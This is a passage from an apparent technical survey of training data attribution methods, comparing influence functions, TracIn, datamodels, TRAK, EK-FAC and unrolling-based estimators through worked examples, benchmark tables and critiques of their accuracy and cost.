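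Computing every term takes time proportional to T², so the practical version uses only the latest term in each sum and evaluates it at a few checkpoints. Using more than five checkpoints brought little improvement. Diff-In took 16.2 hours to score the 12 million image–text pairs in the CC12M dataset using only the last layer of the image encoder, compared with 15.9 hours for TracIn and 16.1 for DVEmb. A version of Diff-In that uses only the final checkpoint took 3.2 hours.

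The formula is hard to reconcile with the quantity it should estimate. If the first batch is the full training set, the first step changes the gap by exactly (η/n)∇ℓ(z; θ₀), but the formula has no such term. For the first three steps of the four-number run, the formula as printed gives a shift of +1.09 for removing the 10, while the exact shift is −1.99.

Nevertheless, Tan and colleagues report the highest accuracy for Diff-In in a test with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 for 20 passes. For each method, they took the 30 examples with the highest scores and compared these scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. They also measured the LDS:

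| Method | Correlation, SGD | Correlation, Adam | LDS, SGD | LDS, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.328 | 0.357 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| EK-FAC | 0.354 | 0.389 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| TracIn | – | – | 0.187 | 0.172 |
| SGD-influence | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| DVEmb | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.214 | 0.206 |
| Diff-In | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.271 | 0.264 |

All the methods that follow changes through training did better than those that use only the final model. But each method's correlations are based on different examples, so small gaps between them mean little. The paper also says SGD-influence was too slow to run in this comparison, but lists results for it. Diff-In's good results suggest that the code may differ from the printed formula, or that the scores rank examples well for some other reason.

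### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

SGD-influence and DVEmb assume plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters for models trained with AdamW. They derived AdamW-influence, which follows the effect of removing an example through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages, m and v. Tracking all three instead of only the parameters takes three times as much computation and working memory, but the final embeddings stay the same size.

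Deng and colleagues compute the scores on a random subset of the parameters. For language models, they average the scores over ten such subsets. Random projection doesn't work here because AdamW scales each parameter separately and a projection mixes the parameters together.

The experiment measured an example's true effect by removing it from one step of a fixed run and repeating the remaining steps with the same batches. If training uses an example three times, the other two uses remain, and no other example moves to a different batch. A high correlation between the scores and these effects therefore does not show that the scores would predict the result of deleting the example entirely and training a new model.

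These are the rank correlations between the estimated and true effects for models trained with AdamW:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
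| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When they trained the MNIST networks with plain gradient descent instead, the SGD formula was better, with a correlation of 0.707 against 0.047 for the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The gain therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimiser. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that SGD-influence did about as well with Adam as with SGD, but they tested full retraining on only 30 examples.

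Correcting for the optimiser does not remove the error from linear approximation. This error accumulates with each training step, and larger learning rates add more of it, so estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

The two causes combine in the GPT-2 results. Training took 48 steps on 512 blocks of 256 tokens, and 96 steps on twice as much data. In the longer run, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵.

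All these runs were very short. The Llama run ended after 64 steps, while the learning rate was still rising during the 100-step warm-up, so the actual learning rates were lower than those in the table. Pretraining a language model takes many thousands of steps, usually at higher learning rates, so the estimates would probably be much less accurate for examples from early in such a run.

A lower learning rate did not always make the estimates more accurate. For the convolutional network trained with plain gradient descent, the SGD formula's correlation peaked at 0.808 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and was about 0.6 at lower rates. At very small learning rates, later steps barely alter an example's effect, so the remaining error probably comes from using only some of the parameters.

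Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of which examples have the least reliable scores. It uses quantities from the original run and one extra Hessian-vector product per step. On the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error in the estimated parameter change was between 0.83 and 0.89, so users could identify doubtful scores without retraining.

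## Datamodels and TRAK, which learn influence from several trained models

Unrolling follows one training run in detail. Another approach ignores the individual steps and trains many models on random subsets of the data, so that every model provides evidence about every training example.

### Comparing models trained with and without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, train each model on a random, fixed-size subset of the training data. To estimate a training example's influence on a query, they take the share of models trained with the example that classify the query correctly, and subtract the corresponding share for models trained without it.

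Measuring leave-one-out influence for 50,000 examples to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes millions of runs. With shared subsets, the number of runs no longer depends on the size of the dataset. If there are t models and each subset contains a fraction p of the data, the mean squared error is at most about

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t).

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on 70% of the training data. The bound allows a typical error of up to 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.049 for ImageNet, so the method can reliably detect only effects of several percentage points or more. They looked for pairs in which a training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models produced 1,095 and 1,062 such pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

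They also checked the pairs by retraining. Removing all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 matching test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Those test images accounted for almost the entire drop in accuracy on the full set of 10,000.

Retraining only the last layer, the shortcut from the section on Arnoldi iteration, was 720 times faster but found only 38 training images with self-influence above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining.

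### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use the same kind of subsets but fit all the influences on a query together. A datamodel predicts the query's output after training on a subset S as

g(S) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples in S.

The weights minimise the average squared prediction error plus a penalty λΣ|wᵢ|, which sets many weights to zero. The output is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a positive weight marks a helpful example.

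In the running example, there are six ways to train on two of the four numbers. The table compares the average losses on the query 2 and gives the weights that best predict the negative loss, without a penalty:

| Number | Average loss with it | Average loss without it | Difference | Datamodel weight | Leave-one-out influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 6.08 | +4.00 | +3 | +2.50 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 5.42 | +2.67 | +2 | +1.56 |
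| 3 | 3.42 | 4.75 | +1.33 | +1 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 8.08 | 0.08 | −8.00 | −6 | −2.00 |

The differences are larger than the leave-one-out influences because each number matters more in a set of two than in a set of four. They are exactly 4/3 of the weights. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the two estimators agree up to a constant factor as the number of half-size subsets grows, if the datamodel has no penalty and predicts only whether the query is classified correctly. In practice, their datamodels predicted outputs much better than the simple differences. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, the larger number of models and the use of margins, which contain more information than right-or-wrong results.

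Even weights fitted directly to the outcomes reach an LDS of only 0.90, the same as exact leave-one-out scores earlier, because the prediction is still a sum. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* instead fits functions with interactions. One of its experiments divides the data into eight groups, which makes it feasible to train on all 256 combinations of groups. Two of the groups teach the same relation.

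### The number of models

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNet-9 networks on subsets containing half of CIFAR-10, and 1.5 million on subsets containing a tenth. Each run on half the data took 17 seconds on one A100 processor, so 300,000 runs take about a week on eight of them. Further queries reuse the same networks and require only new regressions.

The penalty matters because there are 50,000 weights to estimate. Without it, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new outcomes worse than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

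On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and average actual margins exceeded 0.99. It is this high partly because it pools many test images, some of which are easier than others whatever the subset. A harder test used the weights to choose which training images to remove. For 20% of the test images examined, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images was enough to cause a misclassification. The estimate from the best of the other methods tested, which included influence functions and TracIn, was more than 600.

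The size of the subsets affects what the weights measure. If an example has one duplicate, about a quarter of subsets with 50% of the data leave out both copies, so the fit can capture their joint effect and divide it between them. Only about 1% of subsets with 90% of the data leave out both. Small subsets therefore suit predictions that depend on large groups of similar examples, while large subsets are better for isolating the few examples behind an unusual prediction.

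Averaging over many runs also reduces the noise found in a single model's scores. One network may rely on the background of an image because of its random starting parameters, and its gradients and influence scores will reflect this however accurately we invert the Hessian. Another network may rely on something else, so averaging over networks cancels much of this variation.

The result describes what the training procedure does on average. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that this is not the only valid target when explaining one particular model.

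Training thousands of copies of a large model is infeasible. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) notes that even an application to machine unlearning, which requires less accuracy, took more than 10,000 models. Small models might replace large ones for this purpose, since *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences models consistently across scale.

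### TRAK step by step

TRAK stands for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel", where the kernel is a measure of similarity based on the trained network's gradients. Park and colleagues designed it to predict retraining outcomes as datamodels do, but from far fewer models. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. **Linearise the output.** Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and let f = log(p/(1 − p)). The training loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), as in logistic regression. TRAK replaces f with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f.
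2. **Project the gradients.** It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a vector φ with only k entries. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.
3. **Solve the regression.** With the projected training gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ, it computes φ(z')ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) for query z' and training example z. This comes from the Newton step for removing one example from a logistic regression.
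4. **Weight by the error.** It multiplies the result by 1 − p(z), so examples that the network already fits well get small scores.
5. **Average over models.** It repeats these steps for M networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. It averages the results of step 3 and the errors separately, then multiplies the two averages.
6. **Remove small scores.** An optional last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two-class tasks.

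Park and colleagues use random subsets in step 5 because a datamodel weight is roughly an average of leave-one-out influences over many subsets. In principle, each network should score only the examples it trained on, but scoring the whole training set worked slightly better.

The same steps apply to the four-number example if we use θ as the output and the slope of the squared error in place of 1 − p. Every gradient of θ is 1, so ΦᵀΦ = 4. The error for the 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, and its score is 6/4 = 1.5. Including the 10 should therefore raise θ by 1.5, the same as the influence function's estimate.

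### What TRAK shares with influence functions

This agreement follows from the form of the classification loss, whose gradient is −(1 − p)∇f and whose second derivative with respect to f is p(1 − p). If we skip the projection and weight each training example by p(1 − p) in ΦᵀΦ, steps 1 to 4 give the influence formula with Gauss–Newton curvature.

| Part of TRAK | Counterpart in a Gauss–Newton influence function |
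|---|---|
| Straight-line approximation of the output | The same |
| Error factor 1 − p | The same, as part of the loss gradient |
| Inverse of ΦᵀΦ | The same apart from the missing weights p(1 − p) |
| Log-odds f as the quantity to explain | Usually the query's loss |
| Random projection | An optional shortcut, already in use for linear models |
| Average over models trained on subsets | None |
| Removal of small scores | None |

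Park and colleagues tested the main parts on networks that distinguish cats from dogs, using 2,000 projected dimensions:

| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard TRAK, without step 6 | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| With the weights p(1 − p) | 0.403 |
| Averaging only after multiplying by the error | 0.416 |
| Without the error factor | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

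The inverse matters most, because without it TRAK reduces to an error-weighted dot product of gradients. The theoretically correct weights make the scores worse. This may be because p(1 − p) is close to zero for every example the network fits well, so the weighted matrix depends on few examples and is harder to invert.

### How far to compress the gradients

Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve dot products. But step 3 also inverts a matrix, and *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma does not cover the inversion. For example, suppose two parameters have curvatures 100 and 1, and both the training example and the query have the gradient (0, 1). The exact score is 1. A projection that adds the two coordinates leaves the gradient's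 length at 1, but the combined direction has a curvature of 101, so the score falls to 1/101.

They prove that, without damping, projection preserves all scores between training gradients only if the projection dimension k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. In a large network, this rank is usually about the number of training examples. TRAK uses fewer dimensions than this, with 20,000 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 15,000 for 1.28 million ImageNet images.

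TRAK nevertheless predicts retraining better with moderate compression. On the cat and dog task, its LDS rose with k and then fell, and averaging more models raised the best k. Park and colleagues suggest that a small projection also acts as regularisation.

Explicit damping lowers the required size. With damping λ, k must be proportional to the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all curvatures h. For the curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 with λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is 2.0 instead of 3, because the flattest direction adds only 0.09. Hu and colleagues recommend first using a large k to find the damping with the best LDS, then setting k to a multiple of the effective dimension. A multiple between 10 and 100 was enough in their tests, which used 5,000 training examples.

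Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that TRAK's straight-line approximation can cause errors as large as the influence itself, while its leave-one-out formula adds almost none. TRAK can therefore separate very influential examples from unrelated ones, but it doesn't preserve the exact ranking of examples.

Too much compression also destroys this separation. It shrinks an example's influence on itself in proportion to k/d, where d is the number of parameters, but its influence on unrelated queries only in proportion to √(k/d). In a simulation with 200 parameters, the ratio of the 5th percentile of self-influence to the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated queries was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.11 with half the dimensions. With a tenth of the dimensions it was 0.42, and the two groups overlapped. The proofs assume fewer parameters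 than training examples, which is not true of most large networks.

### How many models TRAK needs

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels fitted to as many as 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks, and TRAK reached comparable accuracy with more than 100 times less computation on average. The two methods' individual scores still differ considerably. Even with 100 models, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the nonzero datamodel weights. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) can be much higher than this correlation suggests because it adds up thousands of scores, and many of their errors cancel.

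TRAK is much less accurate with few models. On the cat and dog task, a single model gave an LDS of 0.096, compared with about 0.5 for a large ensemble. TRAK with a single model and no subsets is essentially a compressed influence function, so most of the improvement comes from averaging over models.

Several checkpoints from each training run can replace some of the separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, while 100 separate runs gave 0.355. Stopping training early also saves time. With 100 models and a smaller projection, the LDS was 0.265 after 10 passes over the data and 0.308 after 25. Vary and colleagues show how to predict a large ensemble's accuracy from a few models, which helps users decide how many to train.

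These savings are unavailable when only the final parameters exist and retraining is too expensive. Steps 1 to 4 still work on that one model, but there are no other models' results to average with. People outside the company that built a model may lack even the parameters or the training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* gives the example of data providers who want to be paid for their contribution but can estimate it only as far as the developer discloses the necessary information.

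## How accurate and how costly the estimators are

The accuracy figures for these estimators come from tests of different abilities, and an estimator can do well on one test and badly on another. Running times depend on the code and the number of queries as well as the method.

### What each test rewards

Retraining without one example is the most direct test of an influence score, but the effect is usually far smaller than the variation between runs. Suppose that removing an example raises the query's expected loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing the standard error of the difference to the size of the effect would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. With only a few runs, a perfect estimator and a useless one would both show a correlation near zero. Fixing the random seed and the order of the data removes most of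 this noise, but the test then favours methods that follow that particular run.

The LDS avoids the problem by changing half the data at once. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, and half of them each raise the query's loss by 0.001 while the rest each lower it by 0.001. The loss then varies between random half-size subsets with a standard deviation of 0.05, 50 times the effect of one example. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would reach a correlation of about 0.75.

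However, the LDS mainly tests how well a method predicts the total influence of groups of examples. Suppose 1,000 examples in a much larger training set influence a query, and their influences have a standard deviation equal to their mean. A method that gives all 1,000 the same score and every other example zero would reach a correlation of about 0.7, without distinguishing between the 1,000.

An estimator can do well at finding wrong labels by giving high scores to examples that the model fits badly, without predicting how a query's loss would change. TracIn did well at this task on CIFAR-10, but when Park and colleagues compared TracIn scores with datamodel weights on the same dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.00.

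Retrieval tests check whether the highest-scoring texts are relevant to the query. A search engine can outscore the estimators on such a test without using the model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short abstracts labelled with the facts they express. They then measured how high each method ranked the abstracts that state a given fact. Their metric was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct abstract always comes first. BM25, a standard keyword search formula, scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

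They then removed abstracts and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the queries by 34%, compared with 10% for those BM25 ranked highest and 12% for those labelled as stating the facts. So although TRAK was worse at finding abstracts that state a fact, it was better at finding the ones the model had learned it from. Removing the labelled abstracts may have had less effect because some labels are wrong, or because the model can also learn a fact indirectly. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

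### The TRAK benchmark of 2023

Park and colleagues compared the main estimators of the time on four tasks: CIFAR-10, a subset of CIFAR-10 containing only cats and dogs, ImageNet, and QNLI, in which a BERT model decides whether a sentence answers a question. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half, and computed the LDS for 2,000 queries. They also averaged the gradient-based methods' estimates over several trained models to improve those methods' scores.

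In the table, M is the number of trained models, A is the time to train one, G is the time to compute its gradients for the whole dataset, and T is the number of checkpoints per run. The last column gives the rank correlation with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Version tested | Computing time | LDS | Correlation with datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Up to 300,000 models for CIFAR-10 | M × A | Highest of the earlier methods | – |
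| TRAK | 100 models for the last column | M × (A + G) | Comparable to datamodels | 0.26 |
| TracIn | Gradients compressed to 500–1,000 numbers | M × (A + T × G) | Well below TRAK | 0.00 |
| GAS | As TracIn, with gradients of equal length | M × (A + T × G) | Same as TracIn | 0.03 |
| Influence function | LiSSA with 5,000 iterations, last layer only | Thousands of Hessian-vector products per query | Well below TRAK | 0.03 |
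| Arnoldi iteration | Gradients of equal length | Much less than LiSSA | Well below TRAK | – |

On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, TRAK reached accuracy similar to that of datamodels 100 to 1,000 times faster. It ran about as fast as the other gradient-based methods. With 100 models, TRAK was about as good as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models at choosing which training images to remove to make a network misclassify a query.

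Removing data gave similar results for CLIP, which matches images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a target pair lowered the similarity between the target's image and caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

The benchmark put influence functions at a disadvantage by limiting them to the last layer, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. ASTRA's later results on the same kind of network suggest that the low scores from 2023 partly reflect the solver. The models also affect the LDS. Park and colleagues removed a final nonlinear function from BERT because its outputs were saturating and lowering the scores.

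### Accuracy and time on language models

Liu and colleagues provide newer figures for language models. They trained three models for 16 steps on 512 short sequences, then repeated each run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the actual changes in loss, followed by the time to score 64 queries on one B200 processor. A dash means the method needed too much memory or disk space, or did not work with the training software.

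| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845, 1,137 s | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, ten samples of 8,192 parameters per layer | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
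| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |

AdamW-influence on a sample of parameters gave the best balance of accuracy and time. But the test repeats a fixed training run, which favors methods that follow the run. That run was also very short and used a low learning rate. With only 50 removed sequences, the gap between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to matter. The times exclude the original training, and methods that follow the run also need a record of it.

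The choice of software affects the times as much as the choice of method. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC with their own library and with a competing one, Bergson, and got nearly the same accuracy. On GPT-2, EK-FAC took 17 seconds with their library and 171 seconds with Bergson. On Qwen2.5, it took 447 seconds with their library and 4,560 seconds with Bergson. MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar all ran in Bergson, so better code might speed them up too.

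Compressing the gradients removes most of the extra computing time that curvature adds. For a model with 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors, the gradient dot product scored 6.9 sequences per second and EK-FAC, which uses curvature, scored 5.6. At that speed, EK-FAC would take about three weeks to score 10 million sequences, about as many as Anthropic's 2023 study searched.

### When only the final model is available

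People who download a published model usually have neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution for these users should measure how sensitive the model is to each example, because they cannot go back and measure what the example contributed. They propose judging estimators against further training. Starting from the final model, an evaluator continues training once on all the data and once without the example, then subtracts the first run's loss on the query from the second's. The subtraction removes the effect of finishing incomplete training, and averaging over many random data orders reduces noise.

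A simple calculation shows why the best approximation depends on the length of the further training. Take the earlier model with two parameters, curvatures of 100 and 1, and a query gradient of (1, 1). Two training examples have gradients (10, 1) and (0, 5). With a learning rate of 0.005, and leaving out the factor 1/n, removing them has these effects on the query's loss to first order:

| Further steps | First example | Second example |
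|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.494 | 1.971 |
| No limit | 1.1 | 5 |

After one step, the effects are in the ratio 11 to 5, the same as the gradient dot products. In the long run, the effects equal the influence function's scores. Their order has reversed by the fifth step because the first example's effect comes mostly from the steep direction, where the parameter soon stops moving.

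Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment task, using 100 random data orders and removing 50 or 100 training examples one at a time. The dot product's scores were among the closest to the real effects at first, but tracked them less closely as training continued. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA held steady or improved, but neither reached the dot product's peak. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data.

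Averaging over more orderings of the training data brought the measured effects closer to the estimates, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orderings. This may explain why influence functions were steadier here than in the study by Schioppa and colleagues, who followed individual runs.

DataInf behaved almost exactly like the dot product, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.95 between their scores. DataInf's formula subtracts a correction from the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of this correction add up to less than 1, so in a layer with thousands of parameters it can change only a few directions substantially, which probably explains the similarity.

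TRAK approximated further training poorly with only one model, consistent with its reliance on averaging over several.

### How much the settings matter

Many published comparisons use each method's default settings, which may not suit the model. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on images of cats and dogs, and GPT-2 on text. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. A change of this size could easily reverse a ranking of methods.

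The settings also interact. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS had fallen at large projection sizes because the method used no damping by default. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, TRAK did badly under weak damping but better than versions with smaller projections once they tuned the damping. They also found that gradients from the fifth pass over the data gave the best results on MNIST but poor ones on cats and dogs, and that later checkpoints were sometimes worse than earlier ones.

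To avoid retraining models just to tune the settings, Wang and colleagues derived a rule for choosing the damping λ from the final model alone. For a query whose gradient has component qᵢ along a direction with curvature hᵢ, define

tₖ = Σᵢ hᵢqᵢ² / (hᵢ + λ)ᵏ.

The indicator is t₂ / √(t₁t₃), which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 under very heavy damping. The rule is to average it over a set of queries and choose the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5. For example, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and a query gradient of (1, 1, 0.2), the indicator is 0.20 at λ = 0.01, 0.50 at λ = 0.06 and 0.61 at λ = 0.1, so the rule gives λ = 0.06.

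The theory shows only when more damping should help, and the threshold of 0.5 comes from experiments. In six combinations of data, model and compression, the rule did much better than no damping and often came close to the best LDS. No fixed percentile of the eigenvalues worked as consistently. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the derivation covers only influence functions that use the empirical Fisher.

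### The controlled test on pretraining text

The November 2026 study by Sindlinger and colleagues, which trained models with and without the sentences that have a chosen property, covered facts and four grammatical properties:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars";
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself";
- word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?";
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

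Each test compares a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, withholding the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, and on questions from 59% to 45%. Accuracy on "there" sentences stayed high, perhaps because the filter missed some of them.

Facts were harder to isolate. The model trained on Wikipedia answered correctly for 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose two parts, such as a country and its capital, appeared together at least ten times in its training text. Withholding the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Some answers improved, because a model whose training text never mentioned Warsaw was less likely to give it instead of Prague as the Czech capital.

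Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Two models guessing at random on the grammar tests would produce this result a quarter of the time, so some of these queries may not depend on the withheld sentences. This is especially likely for questions, where accuracy was close to chance. Other selection criteria led to substantially the same conclusions.

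They then scored five million sentences, plus the supporting sentences for each fact. To cancel the effect of shared words, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the best share of the top ten sentences that any influence method achieved for the largest model on each corpus:

| Property | Share of top ten with the property | Keyword search (BM25) |
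|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Worse |

The keyword search has an advantage on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences often differ only in a word such as "himself". It has a disadvantage on facts because subtracting the scores leaves only the answer, such as "France" instead of "Germany". In ordinary use, there is no incorrect sentence whose score can be subtracted. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", questions and facts, but it was not enough for the other two properties.

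Many of the other high-scoring sentences contained related evidence. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", were also common, at 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

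A low share does not prove that the scores are wrong, as the mT5 experiment showed. Removing the highest-scoring sentences and retraining would test the scores directly. The study also used only one random seed for each amount of training text.

### How far the methods agree

Another November 2026 study, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), measured how much 12 ways of scoring documents agree, but did not test which ones are right. Four use gradients, including one with an inverse Hessian. Three use the model's internal activations or attention patterns, two use separate text-embedding models, and three use word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks and scored 1,000 documents in each case.

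The methods were compared by rank correlation across all the documents, and by how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same type. Between methods of different types, it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap and embeddings. Correlations between gradient methods and embeddings were negligible. These patterns were similar across models and tasks. Filtering a corpus by keywords or embeddings before computing gradients may therefore discard many of the documents that the gradient method would rank highest.

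The nearest neighbours of individual documents helped explain the differences. Word overlap often grouped documents that shared a prompt template. Gradients sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the two have little vocabulary in common.

The gradient dot product and the inverse-Hessian method had almost no rank correlation, but each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. This needs a different explanation from Schoenegger and Roth's, which is that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. Kendall's tau, one of their rank correlations, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so a tau near zero means the methods agree on only about half of all pairs.

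The accuracy and the average tau probably differ because each query gets its own prediction rule, which can reverse the other method's ranking. An accuracy of 0.8 then means a tau of about +0.6 or −0.6. If the sign varies between queries, the average tau can be near zero while the accuracy stays high. In that case, the inverse Hessian would reverse the dot product's ranking for many queries, which could happen if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues or if the solver diverged. Someone using the dot product as a substitute to save compute would not know which rankings to reverse.

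### The main estimators compared

All the estimators in the table need the training data. "Fixed run" means repeating one training run with the same starting parameters and data order.

| Estimator | Effect it estimates | What it needs | Curvature | Time and memory | Best-supported use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with LiSSA or conjugate gradient | Small weight change near the final model | Final model | Hessian or Gauss–Newton | Up to thousands of matrix products per query; little memory | Convex and small models | Sensitive to damping; poor at predicting full retraining of deep networks |
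| EK-FAC | Same | Final model | Gauss–Newton, factored by layer | One fit per model, then training gradients; large factors unless compressed | Many queries on language models | Ignores curvature between layers |
| ASTRA | Same | Final model | Gauss–Newton, solved iteratively from EK-FAC | EK-FAC fit plus up to about 200 iterations per query | Predicting retraining on subsets | Iterations repeat for every query |
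| Arnoldi iteration | Same | Final model | Strongest directions only | Long set-up with many stored vectors; fast queries | Finding corrupted translations | Drops flat directions that can dominate the score |
| DataInf | Same | Final model | Empirical Fisher with a changed order of averaging | Gradient dot products, no iterations | LoRA fine-tuning | Often almost the same as a dot product |
| Gradient dot product | One further training step | Final model | None | One gradient per example | Very brief further training | Accuracy fades with more training |
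| TracIn | Contribution during the training run | Checkpoints and learning rates | None | One pass over the data per checkpoint | Finding wrong labels | Ignores later steps; total depends on run length |
| GAS | Gradient similarity during the run | Checkpoints and learning rates | None | Same as TracIn | Finding injected examples that the model learns easily | Discards gradient size; no use for self-influence |
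| MoSo | Loss on the other training data after removal | Surrogate's checkpoints | None | Surrogate training plus about ten gradient passes | Filtering out wrong labels | Inconsistent gains over random selection |
| SGD- and AdamW-influence | Removal from a fixed run | Full log, including optimiser state for AdamW | Hessian at every step | Pass back through the run; very large log | Short runs with the matching optimiser | Errors grow with learning rate and run length |
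| DVEmb | Removal from a fixed run | Full log of gradients | Empirical Fisher at every step | Large stored embeddings; fast queries | Showing when in training examples matter | Assumes plain gradient descent |
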